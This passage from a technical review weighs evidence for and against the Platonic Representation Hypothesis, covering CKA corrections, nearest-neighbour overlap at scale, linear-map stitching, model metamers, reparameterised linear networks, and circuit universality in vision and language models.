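A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.10/0.70 ≈ 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions and 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while neighbour overlap still had a correlation of about 0.85. They conclude that the trend in overall geometry largely disappears, but 0.45 is still a moderate correlation.

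A version of CKA that responds only to small distances showed no alignment after the correction. The models seem to place the same inputs near each other, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in more than scale. Neighbour overlap depends only on the order of the distances, while CKA also depends on their size. Two networks could therefore agree on the order of distances at every scale and still have a low CKA score, so the contrast between the measures doesn't establish that agreement is only local.

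### Larger test sets

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether vision and language models still find the same neighbours when there are more candidates. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries but searched among up to 15 million captioned images. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With only 1,024 candidates, a neighbour may have little in common with the query. The vision model might find a car in the same pose when there are millions, while the language model finds a caption about the same car model.

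When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of candidates at each size, agreement stayed stable. The vision and language models therefore agree on broad categories. Among a million candidates, better language models had no advantage when the ten nearest neighbours were compared, but they did when the nearest 1% were compared.

Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data retained much more overlap on the larger sets, between 0.35 and 0.62. This is encouraging for the Anna Karenina scenario in its original setting, where all the networks learn from images. One pair was just two sizes of OpenLLaMA, but another was DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which differ in both objective and training data.

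Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to check whether the 2024 trend continued. It did not continue on four tests of reasoning and knowledge. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than using the newer models' average for every model. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. The vision model was always DINOv2, which may have limited the agreement, although the result was similar for all four sizes of DINOv2.

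They conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure but organise the details differently. The neighbour results fit this well, but another of their tests fits it less well. On ImageNet photographs with long captions, they correlated the two models' lists of distances between images. Within classes, the correlation between vision and language models was 77 to 85% as high as between two vision models. For class averages it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. So on this measure the shortfall is about the same for details as for coarse structure.

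### What remains after the corrections

The two critiques also conflict. Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found is coarse, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the set.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) responds to both. It attributes the collapse on larger sets at least partly to the measure. A fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance when the candidates are denser, so the test becomes stricter and any imperfect match would eventually fail it. But pairs of models trained on the same kind of data passed the test far more easily, so agreement between images and text seems coarser than agreement between two vision models.

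*From Plato to Aristotle* also shows that the correction for depth can itself remove the trend in CKA, and concludes that convergence in overall geometry is still an open question. This could happen if, for example, one pair of layers has a real score of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.10, while another has a real score of 0.45 that is due entirely to chance. The correction compares the highest real score, 0.50, with the highest shuffled score, about 0.45, and gives a corrected score of only 0.09. If the first pair were corrected on its own, it would score 0.44.

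The evidence that better models have more similar geometry currently rests mainly on neighbour overlap. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the same point about the link between performance and similarity. Ciernik and colleagues' results in vision are another reason for caution, because many of their accurate ImageNet models had dissimilar representations.

### How much a linear map can hide

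Allowing a linear map between representations can hide real differences between them. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured this risk with 20 vision models and a task in which people had picked the odd one out of three photographs. They fitted a linear map to each model's final representation to predict the human choices, then used each fitted model to generate artificial choices. They refitted all 20 models to each set of artificial choices and checked which model predicted it best.

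Even with millions of choices to learn from, the model that had generated the choices predicted them best in fewer than 80% of the simulations. Avitan and Golan attribute the errors mainly to how the linear map changes a model's geometry. Good linear prediction thus doesn't prove that two models have the same representation. But picking a model at random would be right only 5% of the time, so many differences between models are still detectable after a linear map. The artificial choices were also as noisy as human ones, which makes the test harder than comparing activations directly.

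### Inputs that only one network confuses

Before invariance-aware stitching, other methods tested invariances without stitching. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda et al., 2022) generated images that one network represents almost identically and measured how similarly a second network represents them. The result depends on which network is used to generate the images. For example, a network that ignores both colour and position shares every invariance of one that ignores only colour, but the second network does not share the first's invariance to position.

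Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated images and sounds that a network represents almost exactly as it represents a given natural image or sound. People often could not recognise the ones generated from late layers, and other networks generally had trouble with the same ones. Feather and colleagues concluded that each network has invariances of its own in addition to those its task requires. This counts against the invariance version of the claim for ordinary networks, even if their responses to natural inputs are similar.

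Adversarial training may make networks' representations more similar. Jones and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, found that networks with different architectures were less similar than the usual scores indicate, but that similarity increased with robustness to adversarial changes. They suggest that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. If so, high accuracy on unaltered images isn't enough for convergence, because a network can achieve it without being robust.

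### One function, many representations

Even networks that compute exactly the same function can differ internally. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses a linear network that turns an input $x$ into hidden activations $W_1x$ and then computes the output $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activations but leaves the output unchanged.

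For example, suppose that the network must reproduce the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). If neither layer changes anything, the hidden activations are also (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Now let

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-9\\0&10\end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden activations become (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), which point in almost the same direction, and the output is still correct. So two networks can compute the same function without having the same geometry. This example doesn't contradict the linear-map version of the claim, since Q is itself a perfect stitch.

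A linear match can still fail when one network's hidden layer contains information that the task doesn't need and the other network lacks. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, how well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on which network had this extra information, and much less on whether the two computed the same function.

Why, then, do trained networks often look alike? Braun and colleagues suggest that one reason may be robustness to noise in the weights. With suitably scaled random errors in the weights, the expected loss increases with

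$$\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2$$

where the columns of X are the inputs. In the example, this sum is 4 for the original network and about 184 for the altered one, which needs large output weights to undo Q. All solutions with the smallest possible sum have the same geometry. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not narrow the choice in this way, and neither does good performance on new data.

They also altered a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits. Before the alteration, the network's representation reflected the digit classes. Afterward, its hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, but its predicted class for every training image stayed the same. Ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce such a network.

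These results can support both sides of the debate. Networks can succeed at the same task with different geometries, but a bias toward small weights and activations could make their geometries the same. This would be a more specific form of the simplicity bias that Huh and colleagues propose, and convergence would then be partly a product of the training method.

### Do networks carry out the same steps?

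Researchers compare computations by looking at circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a particular step. A popular test case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour dial. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that small networks trained on the same additions learned different algorithms. Some added the numbers like rotations of a clock hand, while others averaged the two numbers' positions on the dial and worked out the answer from the midpoint. Small changes in a network's settings or starting weights could change which algorithm it learned.

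McCracken and colleagues (2025) disagree with this reading, arguing in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that such solutions are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Much of this dispute is about how detailed a description has to be before two computations count as different. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) had studied a wider family of mathematical tasks and found that their networks all used circuits from one family, but that the particular circuits varied from network to network.

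*Model Alignment Search* offers a more direct test. The method rotates each network's activations to separate the directions that affect a chosen behaviour from the rest. It then copies the activity in those directions from one network into the other and checks whether the behaviour changes as it should. For instance, if a network has counted five objects and receives the activity for eight from another network, it should continue as if it had counted eight.

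The tests used small networks that had to produce as many symbols as they had seen, or a number derived from that count, such as its remainder after division by four. All the networks were almost perfectly accurate, but the recurrent ones, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, could encode numbers differently depending on the task. The computation version of the claim therefore doesn't extend to networks that have learned different tasks, even when those tasks all begin with counting.

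### Evidence from language models

Bansal and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so their results left open whether language models converge. Chen and colleagues have since used stitching to show that language models of different sizes contain linearly related information, although a linear map lost some accuracy. The evidence on geometry is stronger. Koepke and colleagues compared six language models from several families on captions of ImageNet photographs. Within each class, the models' distances between captions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

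This agreement doesn't extend to most individual neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the others. Csiszárik and colleagues had seen something similar in image classifiers.

Circuits may be more consistent than single neurons. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) tracked how models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters performed several simple language tasks over the course of training. The components that performed a task sometimes changed, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same. This is some of the best evidence for shared computation in language models, but the models came from one family with a common design and training text, so it provides little evidence about models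 that differ in either.

Models that start from the same pretrained weights can also diverge. *Model Alignment Search* compared copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model after fine-tuning some to produce toxic text and others to avoid it. The method detected a mismatch between them.
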